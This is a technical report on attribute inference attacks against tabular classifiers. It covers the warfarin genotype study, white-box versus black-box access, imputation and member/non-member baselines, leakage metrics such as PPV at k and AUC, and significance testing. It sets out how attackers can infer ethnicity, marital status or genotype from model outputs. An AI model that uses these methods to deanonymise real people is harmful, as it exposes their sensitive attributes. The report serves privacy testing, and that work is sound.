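# White-box attribute inference on tabular models with a gradient-boosted attacker

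## What attribute inference is, and what the attacker can see

Attribute inference is a privacy attack on machine learning models. The attacker knows most of the facts in a person's record and uses a trained model, called the target model, to infer one they don't know. This unknown fact, called the sensitive attribute, is typically something like ethnicity, marital status or a genetic marker. The target model is usually built to predict something else.

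The target models are tabular classifiers. Tabular data is a table with one row per person and one column per fact, and a classifier sorts the rows into classes. Suppose a model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. One row of its training data describes a divorced 41-year-old woman with a master's degree who manages a hospital ward and works 45 hours a week. The model gives her a probability of 0.37 of earning more than $90,000 and 0.63 of earning less, so it correctly puts her in the lower class. An attacker who knows her age, degree, job and hours might try to infer her marital status from the model.

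The attacker could also guess the target's marital status. Most people of her age and job may well be married, and a census table would show this. Filling a gap from the known columns without the model is called imputation, and most of the difficulty in testing for attribute inference is in measuring what the model adds to it.

Definitions of attribute inference differ on whether the target's record must be in the training data. NIST, the US standards agency, requires this in its glossary entry *attribute inference attacks*. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, also attack training records, but they take up Graham Cormode's argument that a model poses a privacy risk if it helps a stranger guess better about someone, whether or not that person's record was in the training data. The wider definition suits a tester better, provided the results separate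 people in the training data from people outside it. Withholding a record prevents leaks that come from contributing it, but doesn't protect the person from patterns the model learned from everyone else.

### Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) set out the basic version. The attacker has a complete record, can query the target model, and trains a second model to recognise how the target's predictions differ between its training data and other inputs. Records in the training data are called members and all others non-members, so the ward manager is a member.

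Comparing an attack's accuracy on members and non-members helps to find the cause of a leak. If the attack recovers marital status equally well for both groups, it is relying on patterns in the population. If it does better on members, the model has probably retained something about those particular people.

"Model inversion" has two meanings, which *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) traces to the same group of researchers. One is attribute inference as described above. The other is reconstructing a typical input for a class, such as a recognisable face for a given name. Reconstruction can succeed without matching any single training image, whereas a guess about marital status is right or wrong for one person. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) uses "model inversion" as a synonym for attribute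 inference. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for reconstruction, as does this report.

Attribute inference and model inversion need different measures of success. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of model predictions, classes attribute inference as partial inversion. It still proposes judging a reconstructed image by its likeness to the original, and a guessed attribute against what an attacker could already infer from class frequencies and proxies, which are harmless-looking columns that correlate with the sensitive one.

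### The warfarin study

The attack dates from 2014, and its first target was a model for dosing warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers had published a linear regression that predicts a patient's stable dose from demographics, medical history and genotype. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) used such a model to infer a patient's genotype from their stable dose and demographics.

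The model's training data covered 2,644 patients from an international consortium. The attacker knew a patient's stable dose, some or all of the non-genetic columns, how common each value of each column was, and how large the model's errors tended to be. The attack added each possible genotype to the patient's record in turn and ran each completed record through the model. It then weighted each genotype by how common it was and by how close the predicted dose came to the real one, and guessed the genotype with the highest weight.

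The attack inferred the VKORC1 variant correctly for up to 58% of patients, while always guessing the most common variant was right for 36%. A regression trained on the same data to predict the genotype directly did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the regression was more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time. Patients in the training data were slightly more exposed than others, by about three percentage points of accuracy for VKORC1.

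The 22-point gain measures the model, the dose and the background columns together. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues point out in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* (2016) that the known doses in the dataset came from doctors, not from the model, so the attacker had a strong outside clue that the 36% guesser lacked. Jayaraman and Evans (2019) mention a related objection that a warfarin dose is itself sensitive medical information, so an attacker who already has it is somewhat unrealistic. These objections don't undermine the method itself, which most later attacks inherit. The attacker tries each possible value and sees which one is most consistent with the model.

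### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see, and there are three levels worth keeping apart:

- **Label only.** The attacker gets the predicted class, in the example "under $90,000", and nothing else.
- **Confidence vector.** The attacker gets the probability of every class, in the example 0.37 and 0.63.
- **Internals.** The attacker can also read the model itself. In a neural network that means the weights and the activations, the numbers that the units inside the network produce for a given row. In a decision tree it means the branches, and the leaf in which the row lands.

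An attacker with what NIST's glossary calls *query access* can submit inputs and get predictions back, which may be labels or confidence vectors. How much more a vector reveals than a label depends on the number of classes. Because the probabilities add up to one, a two-class vector contains only one free number, while a 100-class vector contains 99. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that attack models trained on the limited outputs of two-class face-image models were reduced to simple thresholds.

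The attacker's level of access depends on how the owner releases the model, and sometimes the owner can choose between set levels. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) studied BigML, an online service where people could publish decision trees. An owner could allow only queries to a tree or let anyone download it. The download included a count of the training records that had followed each path through the tree. In both modes, the service also published how common each value of each column was and a table of the model's errors.

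The industry calls these levels "black-box" and "white-box", but the literature uses "white-box" in at least three ways. For Fredrikson and colleagues in 2015, it meant that the attacker can download the model. They used the term inconsistently, describing the warfarin attacker as having white-box access and then observing a few paragraphs later that the attack works without it. Wu and colleagues counted confidence scores as white-box information because a classifier computes them before it picks a label, a standard that would make almost every modern attack white-box.

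In more recent work, white-box access often means access to embeddings, the internal representations that a network computes for its inputs. Tian and colleagues call an attack on predictions black-box and an attack on embeddings white-box. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) also assumes white-box access because its attack uses embeddings. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, defines white-box access more strictly, as knowing the architecture and parameters and being able to compute gradients. It classifies a hidden representation that the interface deliberately exposes as restricted access, along with labels and confidence scores, so an attack on the same embedding can be white-box in one paper and not in another.

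From here on, black-box access means the attacker can query the model but sees only labels or confidence scores. White-box access means the attacker can also read parameters, activations or tree structure. This distinction is close to the one *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) draws between a model's behaviour and the details of its structure. By these definitions, an attacker model (a second model, trained to predict the sensitive attribute) is black-box if it works from confidence vectors and white-box if it works from activations. Anyone comparing two published "white-box" results should check which kind of access each attacker had.

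Besides access to the model, the attacker has the target's other columns, perhaps the target's true class, and auxiliary data, meaning complete records of other people with the sensitive attribute included. Jayaraman and Evans varied the auxiliary data from 50 records to 50,000. Auxiliary data matters as much as access to the model.

### When the attacker sees the person's own output

How much a model can reveal about a sensitive attribute depends on whether that attribute is one of its inputs and whether the attacker sees the model's output for the real person. The invented model takes marital status as an input. The table uses made-up figures to show the model's output for the ward manager's row when only marital status changes, and how common each status is among people with the same values in the other columns.

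| Marital status tried | Share among similar people | Confidence in "over $90,000" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 60% | 0.58 | over |
| Divorced | 15% | 0.37 | under |
| Never married | 25% | 0.31 | under |

Suppose the attacker can query the model and has also seen her real result, on a shared screen or in a log file. If the result is 0.37, the attacker knows she is divorced, because only "divorced" produces that number. Rounding to one decimal would not help her, since the three possible outputs would still differ (0.6, 0.4 and 0.3). If the attacker saw only the label "under", that would rule out "married" and leave "divorced" and "never married" in their original proportion of 15 to 25. The best guess would then be "never married", which is wrong, but the attacker would still have learned that she is not currently married.

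Let *v* be the known columns, *t* the sensitive attribute and *f* the model. The attacker has seen *f*(*v*, *t*), computes *f*(*v*, *t*′) for every possible value *t*′, and discards each value whose output does not match. This exposes the attribute whenever the outputs for its possible values differ. They match only where the model ignores the sensitive column for rows like that person's, or where the output is too coarse to show the difference. A full confidence vector is seldom too coarse, although trees do produce exact ties because rows that land in the same leaf get the same output.

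Jin and colleagues give the example of a health app that recommends insulin. Someone who sees the recommendation and knows the user's age, gender and height can narrow down the user's body mass index, because only some values would have led to that advice. Wu and colleagues formalize this for models whose inputs and output are all yes-or-no. If the attacker knows the output and every other column without error, the attack's success is determined by the attribute's influence, the chance that flipping the attribute changes the output. They also found models for which a small error in the attacker's knowledge makes the attack fail.

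This argument does not depend on the training data, so it holds equally for a customer whose record was used in training and for a new customer.

### When the attacker can only query and knows the true label

More often, the attacker never sees the model's output for the person's real record. They can still try each marital status, but they have no real output to compare the results with. They may know the true label instead. For example, a colleague might know that the ward manager earns less than $90,000. The warfarin attacker was in the same position, with the doctors' dose as the true label.

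The true label is a much weaker clue. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a marital status given everything the attacker knows is proportional to two factors multiplied together:

P(*t* | *v*, *y*) ∝ P(*t* | *v*) × P(*y* | *v*, *t*)

Here *y* is the true label. The first factor is imputation, the "share" column of the table. The second is the chance that somebody with these columns and this marital status has this label, which the model's confidence in *y* estimates. For "under $90,000", the confidence is 0.42 with "married", 0.63 with "divorced" and 0.69 with "never married". Multiplying and rescaling moves "married" from 60% to 49%, "divorced" from 15% to 18% and "never married" from 25% to 33%. The attacker still guesses "married". The model barely shifts the odds here, although it completely revealed her marital status in the previous case.

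Two things could make the attack stronger. Income might depend heavily on marital status once the other columns are fixed, but an attacker with enough complete records could learn this population pattern without the model. The model might also have memorised her row. Mehnaz and colleagues base their attack on memorisation. They expect a model to be right more often, and more confident, when a training record contains its true value than when it contains a false one. Where that happens, the attack can reveal information about members that imputation could not. Jayaraman and Evans found that it happens rarely, at least when attackers can only query the model.

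### When the attribute is not an input

Many organisations respond to this by dropping the sensitive column. The model then computes *f*(*v*) from the other columns alone. Trying out values of *t* is pointless because every row of the table above would show the same confidence, near 0.48 if the model fits well.

For a well-informed attacker the output is now worthless. Someone who knows *v* and can run the model can compute *f*(*v*), so seeing it tells them nothing new about the person:

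P(*t* | *v*, *f*(*v*)) = P(*t* | *v*)

White-box access does not change this, because the activations for her row are also functions of *v*. An attacker who knows every input column and the population's statistics therefore gains nothing from the model.

However, each of those conditions can fail. If the attacker lacks some of the input columns but has seen the model's output for that person, the output carries information about the missing columns and, where they are proxies, about the attribute. Training may also have used the sensitive column even though the model doesn't take it as an input. Some of the fairness methods that Tian and colleagues describe use the sensitive attribute during training to remove it from the model's internal features, so the parameters depend on it.

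The condition that most often fails is that the attacker knows the population statistics. P(*t* | *v*) is a table with an entry for every combination of column values, and 50 complete records are too few to fill it in. A model trained on tens of thousands of rows has already reduced those columns to a few numbers. If marital status correlates with income, the income model's output will correlate with marital status too, and 50 records may be enough to learn a rule from that one number, even though they are far too few to learn one from a dozen columns. The model then supplies population statistics that the attacker could not collect. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* describes an embedding attack of this form. The attacker computes embeddings for auxiliary records, trains a classifier to predict the attribute from them, and applies it to the target's embedding.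 In the paper's example, a model is built to predict eye colour from profile pictures, and an attacker might use its embeddings to infer ethnicity.

### The datasets, and what scarce data does to the attacker

Three public datasets are often used to test tabular models. Adult has about 48,000 records with 14 columns from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Jayaraman and Evans thought the datasets in earlier tests were too small for realistic attacks, so they built two larger ones. Census19 is a modern counterpart of Adult, with 1,676,013 records and 12 columns from 2019 census data and an income threshold of $90,000. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, with ten demographic and medical columns, and the task is to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had.

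In a test on Texas-100X, each attacker picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 candidates, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. With 5,000 auxiliary records, imputation got about 62 of its 100 picks right and a white-box attack got about 64, which is no real difference. With 50 records, imputation got 24 right, slightly worse than picking at random, while the best black-box attack got 33 right and the white-box attack got 50.

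Ethnicity was an input to that model, so the experiment does not cleanly test the case where the owner has dropped the column. The results still fit the argument's prediction that the model helps most when the attacker has the least information. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the serious risk is confined to settings where the training distribution is not public. This is more reassuring for a model of census incomes than for one trained on hospital records.

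## Choosing the baseline and the measure of leakage

An attack score means little until a tester compares it with what someone could guess without the model. In the Texas-100X experiment, the white-box attacker with 50 auxiliary records got 26 more picks right than imputation with the same records, which suggests a serious leak, but 12 fewer than imputation with 5,000 records, which suggests none.

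### Five baselines

The weakest baseline is a uniform random guess, which is right 1/*m* of the time for an attribute with *m* possible values. Beating it shows little, because an attacker can do that by knowing which value is most common. This baseline is good enough only when the values are equally common. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of a 2003 attack by Dinur and Nissim, which reconstructed a column of evenly split ones and zeros.

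Always guessing the most common value is a better baseline. About 72% of the Texas-100X patients are not Hispanic, so an attacker who guesses that for everyone is right about 72% of the time. Some published attacks do worse. In three of four tests by Jayaraman and Evans, this baseline beat three of the attacks they tried. An attack that beats it must be using information about the individual, but that information might come only from the columns the attacker already had.

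Imputation takes the known columns into account. Francis and Wagner imagine a dataset in which 98% of construction workers are men. Guessing "male" for every construction worker would be 98% accurate, so an attack that infers their sex with the same accuracy does no better than that guess, even though it looks alarming next to a 50% baseline.

The choice of baseline was central to a dispute over the 2010 US census. In 2021, in response to a lawsuit against the Census Bureau, John Abowd argued that an attack on the published tables could infer people's race and ethnicity. A year later, Francis showed that assigning everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their block gave better results than the attack. Abowd and colleagues revised the analysis in 2023, excluding people in their block's majority. For the rest, the baseline was a random draw from the minority groups in the block. The attack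 still reached 95% precision, but only for 0.3% of the population.

A weak baseline imputer makes any attack look good. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) makes the related point that "every better imputer is a better attack". The imputer should therefore get the same auxiliary records as the attacker, an equally capable classifier and as much tuning. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of synthetic data, similarly compares its attack with a baseline learned from auxiliary records.

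The next baseline up is imputation that also uses the person's true class. Jayaraman and Evans's imputer uses only the known columns, while their black-box attacks also use the true class, so part of any gain over the imputer could come from the class. For example, 60% of people with the ward manager's age, degree, job and hours are married. Someone who knows only those columns can only pick married people from this group at random, and is right 60% of the time. Someone who also knows each person's income class can pick those earning over $90,000, of whom 72% are married on the earlier figures. That is a gain of 12 percentage points without using the target model.

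A tester can build this baseline by giving the imputer the true class as an extra column. An attack that still beats it is using information from the model itself. The model may have memorised the person's record, or it may just have been trained on more people's records than the attacker had.

The last baseline separates these two explanations by running the same attack on non-members. Yeom and colleagues, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attacker's advantage as

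advantage = P(correct | member) − P(correct | non-member)

The advantage is the attack's success rate on training records minus its success rate on other records. The subtraction removes general patterns and leaves what the model retained about its training records. A model with zero advantage may still be unsafe to release, because the attack may work equally well on everyone.

Jayaraman and Evans illustrate this with a Texas-100X model trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single record. Their white-box attack was correct for 49% of its picks among members and 48% among non-members, an advantage of 0.01. They compare this with a gain of 0.22 over imputation. The comparison is uneven because the first figure comes from an attacker with 5,000 auxiliary records and the second from an attacker with 50. With 5,000 records, the attack did worse than imputation.

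An attacker can also inflate the advantage by deliberately answering wrongly for non-members. Suppose an attacker can recognise members perfectly but knows nothing about anyone's ethnicity. If they answer "not Hispanic" for members and "Hispanic" for everyone else, they are right for 72% of members and 28% of non-members, which gives an advantage of 0.44. Yeom and colleagues accept this side effect because such an attacker has at least found out who is in the training data. They also considered replacing the non-member run with an ideal guesser who knows the population exactly but has no model. They decided against it, partly because a model that had merely learned a general trend might then appear to leak. That worry applies to any imputer a tester can actually train, but not to an ideal guesser, who would already know the trend.

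The non-member baseline requires non-members from the same population. *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (2026) points out that the usual tests assume the data are a sample. If a model was trained on every customer or every resident, there are no non-members to compare with. Members and non-members must also be independent. Francis and Wagner mention joint bank accounts, where one partner's record in the training data can reveal the other's. A tester should keep such pairs on the same side of the split.

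### Is a population pattern a privacy harm?

The warfarin study shows how much the baseline can affect whether a model is judged vulnerable. Its attack beat always guessing the most common genotype by 22 points, but Francis and Wagner note that it did only three points better on training patients than on held-out ones. They conclude that the original study was wrong to call the model vulnerable. That follows only if it is not a privacy harm to learn something about patients in general and apply it to one of them, and researchers disagree about that.

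In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues argue that predicting people's ethnicity from their names and neighbourhoods does not violate their privacy. They were responding to a paper that had made such predictions and then questioned the Census Bureau's privacy protections. They point out that if a woman moves across the country, the prediction about her changes, because it reflects a general relationship between name, place and ethnicity. They compare this to learning that smoking causes cancer and applying that to a smoker, which is different from learning what is in a particular patient's medical record.

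Others on this side add that comparing what is known about someone before and after a data release is unworkable. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, object that every general finding would then count as a violation. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that blocking statistical inference would defeat the purpose of data meant to preserve statistics, and counts a violation only where the data reveal significantly more about a person because that person was included.

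The opposing view goes back at least to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who wrote in 1977 that a disclosure occurs whenever a release lets someone determine a value more accurately than they could without it. Templ, Thees and Müller (2026) build on this definition in *RAPID*. They accept that preventing all such inference would mean destroying every useful relationship in the data, but they think the risk deserves more attention than it gets. They cite Rainer Mühlhoff's idea of predictive privacy, which can be violated even for people who were never in the data. A violation occurs when someone estimates sensitive information about a person against their will and the estimate leads to treatment that affects that person's wellbeing or freedom.

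Jayaraman and Evans add that it makes no difference to the person harmed whether the inference came from their own record or from everyone else's. They also say that the "science" argument holds only if the attacker could have learned the pattern elsewhere, which is often untrue because the underlying data are not public.

Bun and colleagues compare the released model with the same model trained without this person, which suits someone deciding whether to contribute a record. Templ and colleagues compare it with no release at all, which suits an organisation deciding whether to publish a model. The smoking example is also favourable, because the finding is public and useful to smokers. The public benefit is harder to see when a hospital's model helps a stranger guess patients' ethnicity.

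A tester advising on release should therefore treat gain over imputation as the main result and report the member advantage beside it, because the advantage matters for choosing a remedy. Limiting the influence of individual records can reduce memorisation, but Jayaraman and Evans see no way to reduce leakage that doesn't come from memorisation except restricting access to the model or changing what it discloses.

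### Accuracy, PPV and other measures

Accuracy is the share of people whose value the attacker guesses correctly. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct guesses among people who have the sensitive value and the share among those who don't. Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of people flagged as having the sensitive value who really have it.

These measures can rank the same attacks differently. The table shows four made-up attackers facing 1,000 people, of whom 280 are Hispanic.

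| Attacker | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 72.0% | 50.0% | undefined |
| Flags 100 at random | 100 | 28 | 67.6% | 50.0% | 0.28 |
| Cautious attack | 100 | 62 | 74.4% | 58.4% | 0.62 |
| Broad attack | 500 | 210 | 64.0% | 67.4% | 0.42 |

The cautious attack more than doubles the PPV of a random pick, but its accuracy is only 2.4 points higher than that of an attacker who flags nobody. The broad attack has the highest balanced accuracy of the four but the lowest accuracy. Which one is more dangerous depends on what the attacker wants. Someone compiling a list of people to harass might prefer the broad attack because it finds 210 of the 280 people. An attacker who needs to be fairly sure about each person would choose the cautious one.

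The same thing happens with real data. In Jayaraman and Evans's tests, imputing ethnicity was no more accurate than predicting "not Hispanic" for everyone. But when the imputer had 5,000 auxiliary records and ranked the candidates by its confidence, about 62 of its top 100 were Hispanic. Its confidence never rose above 60% for anyone, so a rule that predicts "Hispanic" only above 50% would seldom do so.

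Jayaraman and Evans recommend measuring positive predictive value (PPV) among the top *k* records, where the attacker scores every candidate and flags the *k* highest. They argue that the greatest risk is a confident and correct guess that someone has a minority value, which an average over everyone can miss. *Position* (2026), a paper on synthetic data, similarly notes that inference risk concentrates on rare or atypical records even when average figures look harmless.

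PPV must be compared with the base rate. A random pick has a PPV of 0.28 for Hispanic patients in Texas-100X but only 0.06 for Asian people in Census19, so a PPV of 0.30 is barely better than chance in the first case and five times chance in the second. PPV also depends on *k*. With 2,800 Hispanic patients among 10,000 candidates, even a perfect attack has a PPV below 1.0 once *k* exceeds 2,800, and any attack that flags all 10,000 has a PPV of 0.28. The tester should fix *k* in advance or choose it on auxiliary records, because picking the *k* with the best PPV on the test records uses answers that a real attacker would not have.

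The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not require a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the sensitive value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If the attacker's score takes only two values, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

AUC can miss an attack that identifies a few people with certainty. Suppose an attacker correctly puts ten of the 280 Hispanic people at the top of the list and ranks everyone else at random. The AUC is about 0.52, barely above chance, while PPV among the top ten is 1.0. AUC suits questions such as whether the model's outputs carry any signal at all, but PPV at a small *k* is more useful for measuring the risk to individuals.

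### Francis and Wagner's proposal

Francis and Wagner accept the principle behind non-member baselines but think earlier versions set the baseline incorrectly. They write about anonymised datasets, where the usual method is to anonymise the data once with the target's record and once without, then run the same attack on both versions.

They point out that the version without the target has also been anonymised, which distorts the data and so weakens the baseline. They also criticise using the attack as its own baseline even when a better predictor exists, and they object to averaging over all targets, because an attacker can often tell which guesses are reliable. In a well-known attack on Netflix data, for instance, the researchers were highly confident about only two of 50 people, so an average over all 50 could make the data look safe.

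One proposed baseline for the attack is the best predictor anyone can train on the original data with the target's record removed, implemented as a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees). It is meant to estimate the best guess possible without that record, and doesn't assume that a real attacker would have the rest of the data. For a tabular classifier, the equivalent would be an imputer trained on the target model's training data, excluding the people under attack.

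This is a much harder baseline to beat than imputation from the attacker's own records. In the Texas-100X test, an imputer with 5,000 records outperformed the attacker who had 50, and an imputer with the model's full 50,000 training records would presumably do even better. The white-box attack with 50 records therefore reveals nothing by this standard, although it reveals a great deal by Jayaraman and Evans's. This is the same disagreement about population patterns as before, and a better baseline can't settle it.

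The second part of the proposal lets the attacker abstain. Each guess comes with a confidence score, and raising the cutoff gives fewer but usually better guesses. Francis and Wagner then combine precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, the precision-recall coefficient (PRC):

PRC = *P* × (1 − (log *R* / log *R*min)^α)

They suggest α = 3 and *R*min = 0.0001, and set PRC equal to *R* when recall is at or below that minimum. They define recall as the share of targets for whom the attacker makes any guess, rather than the usual share of people with the sensitive value whom the attack finds. Their precision covers guesses of every value, so it is not the same as PPV for one sensitive value.

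The formula penalises low recall only lightly until it becomes very low. An attacker who guesses for one target in ten keeps 98% of their precision, while one who guesses for one in a thousand keeps 58%. Francis and Wagner then take the best PRC for the attack and for the baseline, and calculate the anonymity loss coefficient (ALC):

ALC = (PRC of attack − PRC of baseline) / (1 − PRC of baseline)

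Dividing by the room left for improvement gives more weight to gains over a high baseline. A gain of 0.20 gives an ALC of 0.22 if the baseline is 0.10, and 0.80 if it is 0.75. Francis and Wagner consider anything below 0.5 safe. They admit that no evidence supports any particular threshold, as they know of no malicious attack on anonymised data outside research and journalism. Their choice is open to question when the baseline is low. If the best guess without the release is right only 5% of the time, as it might be for somebody's home district, an attack could be right half the time and the release would still count as safe.

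Francis and Wagner tested the measure on nine datasets, anonymising each by swapping values between rows. With 80% of values swapped, the old and new methods agreed that every attack was safe. With 20% swapped, the old method rated as safe about 25% of 8,883 attacks that the new one rated as at risk or serious. A version that kept the new baseline but made the attacker guess for everyone missed 17%, so letting the attacker abstain accounts for much of the difference. Francis and Wagner call the old method's results errors, but they judge them only against their own measure.

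Abstention is the part most worth adopting for classifiers, and PPV at *k* already includes a version of it. A tester can also compare against the stricter baseline to see whether a fully informed guesser would gain anything from the model. That baseline should not replace an imputer limited to the attacker's records, because the limited imputer is needed to measure what a realistic attacker gets from the release.

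### The ceiling for an attacker who sees only the output

A tester can also work out the most any attacker could learn from a given output. Suppose half of the people have the sensitive value and half don't, and the attacker sees the model's output for each person but none of the other columns. Let *P*₁ be the distribution of outputs among people with the value, and *P*₀ the distribution among people without it.

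Any strategy comes down to a set *A* of outputs for which the attacker answers "yes". The attacker is right about people with the value when their output falls in *A*, and right about the others when it falls outside. Since each group is half of the total,

accuracy = ½ *P*₁(*A*) + ½ (1 − *P*₀(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (*P*₁(*A*) − *P*₀(*A*))

The best *A* contains every output that is more common among people with the value. The difference *P*₁(*A*) − *P*₀(*A*) is then as large as it can be, and this maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV for short. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between them. So

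best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁)

Suppose a model gives low, medium or high scores. People with the sensitive value get these scores 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and people without it 50%, 30% and 20%. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the total variation distance is 0.3. No attacker who sees only the score can therefore be right more than 65% of the time. An attacker reaches 65% by answering "yes" for high scores and "no" for the rest.

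If only 28% of people have the value, the same formula still gives a ceiling of 65% for balanced accuracy. The ceiling for ordinary accuracy is 72%, which an attacker could reach by ignoring the score and guessing that nobody has the value. A high score still raises the chance that someone has the value from 28% to 49%.

In a proof in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom and colleagues consider the special case of a regression whose prediction shifts by τ when a balanced yes-or-no attribute changes, and whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The attacker knows the true outcome and picks whichever attribute value makes the model's error smaller. The two attribute values give bell curves a distance τ apart, and the attacker's accuracy is ½ + ½ erf(τ / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function. This is the highest accuracy possible for two such curves, and it is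 69% when σ equals τ.

If the model overfits, so that σ is half of τ for members but equal to τ for non-members, accuracy on members rises to 84% and the advantage is 15 points. But if τ is six times σ for non-members, and an even larger multiple for members, the attacker is right more than 99% of the time for both groups. The advantage, which is Yeom's measure, is then close to zero even though the attribute is almost completely exposed.

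The ceiling applies only to an attacker who sees just the model's output. An attacker who also knows a person's age and job can do better, and the calculation then has to be repeated within each group of similar people. Estimating the distance directly from data is risky. If the model gives full-precision probabilities, almost every person in a test set has a different output, so the two groups appear not to overlap and the estimated distance is near 1. Grouping the outputs into coarse bins reduces this problem, but training an attacker and testing it on fresh records is safer. If the attacker is right 60% of the time for a balanced attribute, the distance is at least 0.2, subject to sampling error.

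### How much of a gain is noise

The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 test records and an accuracy of 72%, it is 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 69% to 75%. For PPV, *n* is only the number of people flagged. If 62 of 100 flags are correct, the standard error is 4.9 points and the interval runs from about 52% to 72%.

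The standard error formula is unreliable when nearly every guess is right. For example, if an attacker flags ten people and is right about all ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Francis and Wagner use the Wilson interval, which handles small samples better and gives a range of 72% to 100% in this case. They add targets until the interval is at most ten percentage points wide.

These formulas account for the choice of test records but not for the randomness in training the target model. Jayaraman and Evans ran each experiment five times and reported the standard deviation across runs. They highlighted a gain only where the attack's mean minus one standard deviation exceeded the imputer's mean plus one standard deviation, which is a sensible screen but not a formal test. Results from one trained model apply to that model, so a tester who wants to draw conclusions about a training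 method has to train several models with it.

An attack and imputation should be compared on the same people. Suppose the attack is right for 740 of 1,000 people and imputation for 720. If these are treated as separate samples, the two-point gain has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the gain could easily be chance. But the two methods will agree about most people, and only the disagreements show which is better. If the attack alone is right for 40 people and imputation alone for 20, the standard error drops to 0.8 points, and a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If the split is 210 to 190, the gain is still two points but the standard error is again 2.0 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, formalises this comparison.

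PPV needs a different method because the two attackers flag different people. The tester can use bootstrapping to estimate how much the difference in PPV varies. This means drawing a new set of candidates at random from the original set, with replacement, letting both attackers pick their top *k* again, recording the difference, and repeating the process a thousand times or more.

A label-permutation test checks whether an attack has found any real signal. The tester shuffles the sensitive attribute among the records, retrains the attacker and scores it again, perhaps 999 times. If nine of the shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the *p*-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. But shuffling the attribute also breaks its link with the known columns, so an attacker that only imputes the attribute from age and job would pass the test easily.

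The tester can isolate the model's contribution by shuffling its outputs among people with similar values in the known columns, while leaving the attribute and known columns in place. This works for an attacker with plenty of auxiliary data. An attacker with very little may benefit even from outputs that only summarise the known columns, and the shuffle can miss that gain, so a paired comparison with imputation is better in that case.

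*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) counts an attack as meaningful only if it beats a baseline predictor that lacks the model's internal representation and the gain is significant under a permutation test. Samuelson is an executive at a technology company and was testing the paper's own protection method against differential privacy, so the paper's test design is more useful than its conclusion. The results still show why a tester needs both conditions. One attack gained 9.4 points with a *p*-value of 0.063, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold, while another gained 8.0 points with a *p*-value of 0.001.

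Samuelson ran the attack on eight datasets for each method. If nothing leaks, eight independent tests at the 0.05 threshold have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A tester who tries many attributes or attacks can divide the threshold by the number of tests, which for eight tests means requiring a *p*-value below about 0.006.

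## Inferring the attribute by trying each possible value

Several attacks on classifiers work like the warfarin attack. The attacker fills in each possible value of the sensitive attribute, queries the target model with each completed record, and compares the outputs with the person's true class, which the attacker already knows. An attribute with two possible values requires two queries per person. All of these attacks are black-box, and they work only if the model takes the sensitive attribute as an input. They differ in how the attacker uses the model's outputs to guess the attribute.

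### The rules

As before, *v* is the known columns, *y* the true class and *t* a candidate value. *V*(*t*) is the model's confidence in the true class when the attacker fills in *t*.

The version that Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published in 2015 needs only predicted labels. The attacker also has to know how common each value is, and the model's confusion matrix, which shows how often the model predicts each class for people whose true class is known. If filling in *t* makes the model predict *y*′, the attacker guesses the *t* with the highest

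P(*t*) × P(model predicts *y*′ | true class is *y*)

If every candidate leads to the same prediction, the second factor is the same for all of them and the attacker guesses the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans object that the rule treats the columns as independent. P(*t*) is how common the value is in the whole population, but it should be how common the value is among people with the same values in the known columns.

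The Yeom attack, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, uses membership inference to infer the attribute. The attacker tests whether each completed record looks like training data and picks the most common value among those that pass. A record passes if *V*(*t*) is above a threshold, assuming that a model is more confident about a record it was trained on than about an altered copy. Yeom and colleagues also proved that any attacker who infers attributes better for members than for non-members can use that ability to infer membership. They did not prove the converse, so attribute inference may be the harder of the two.

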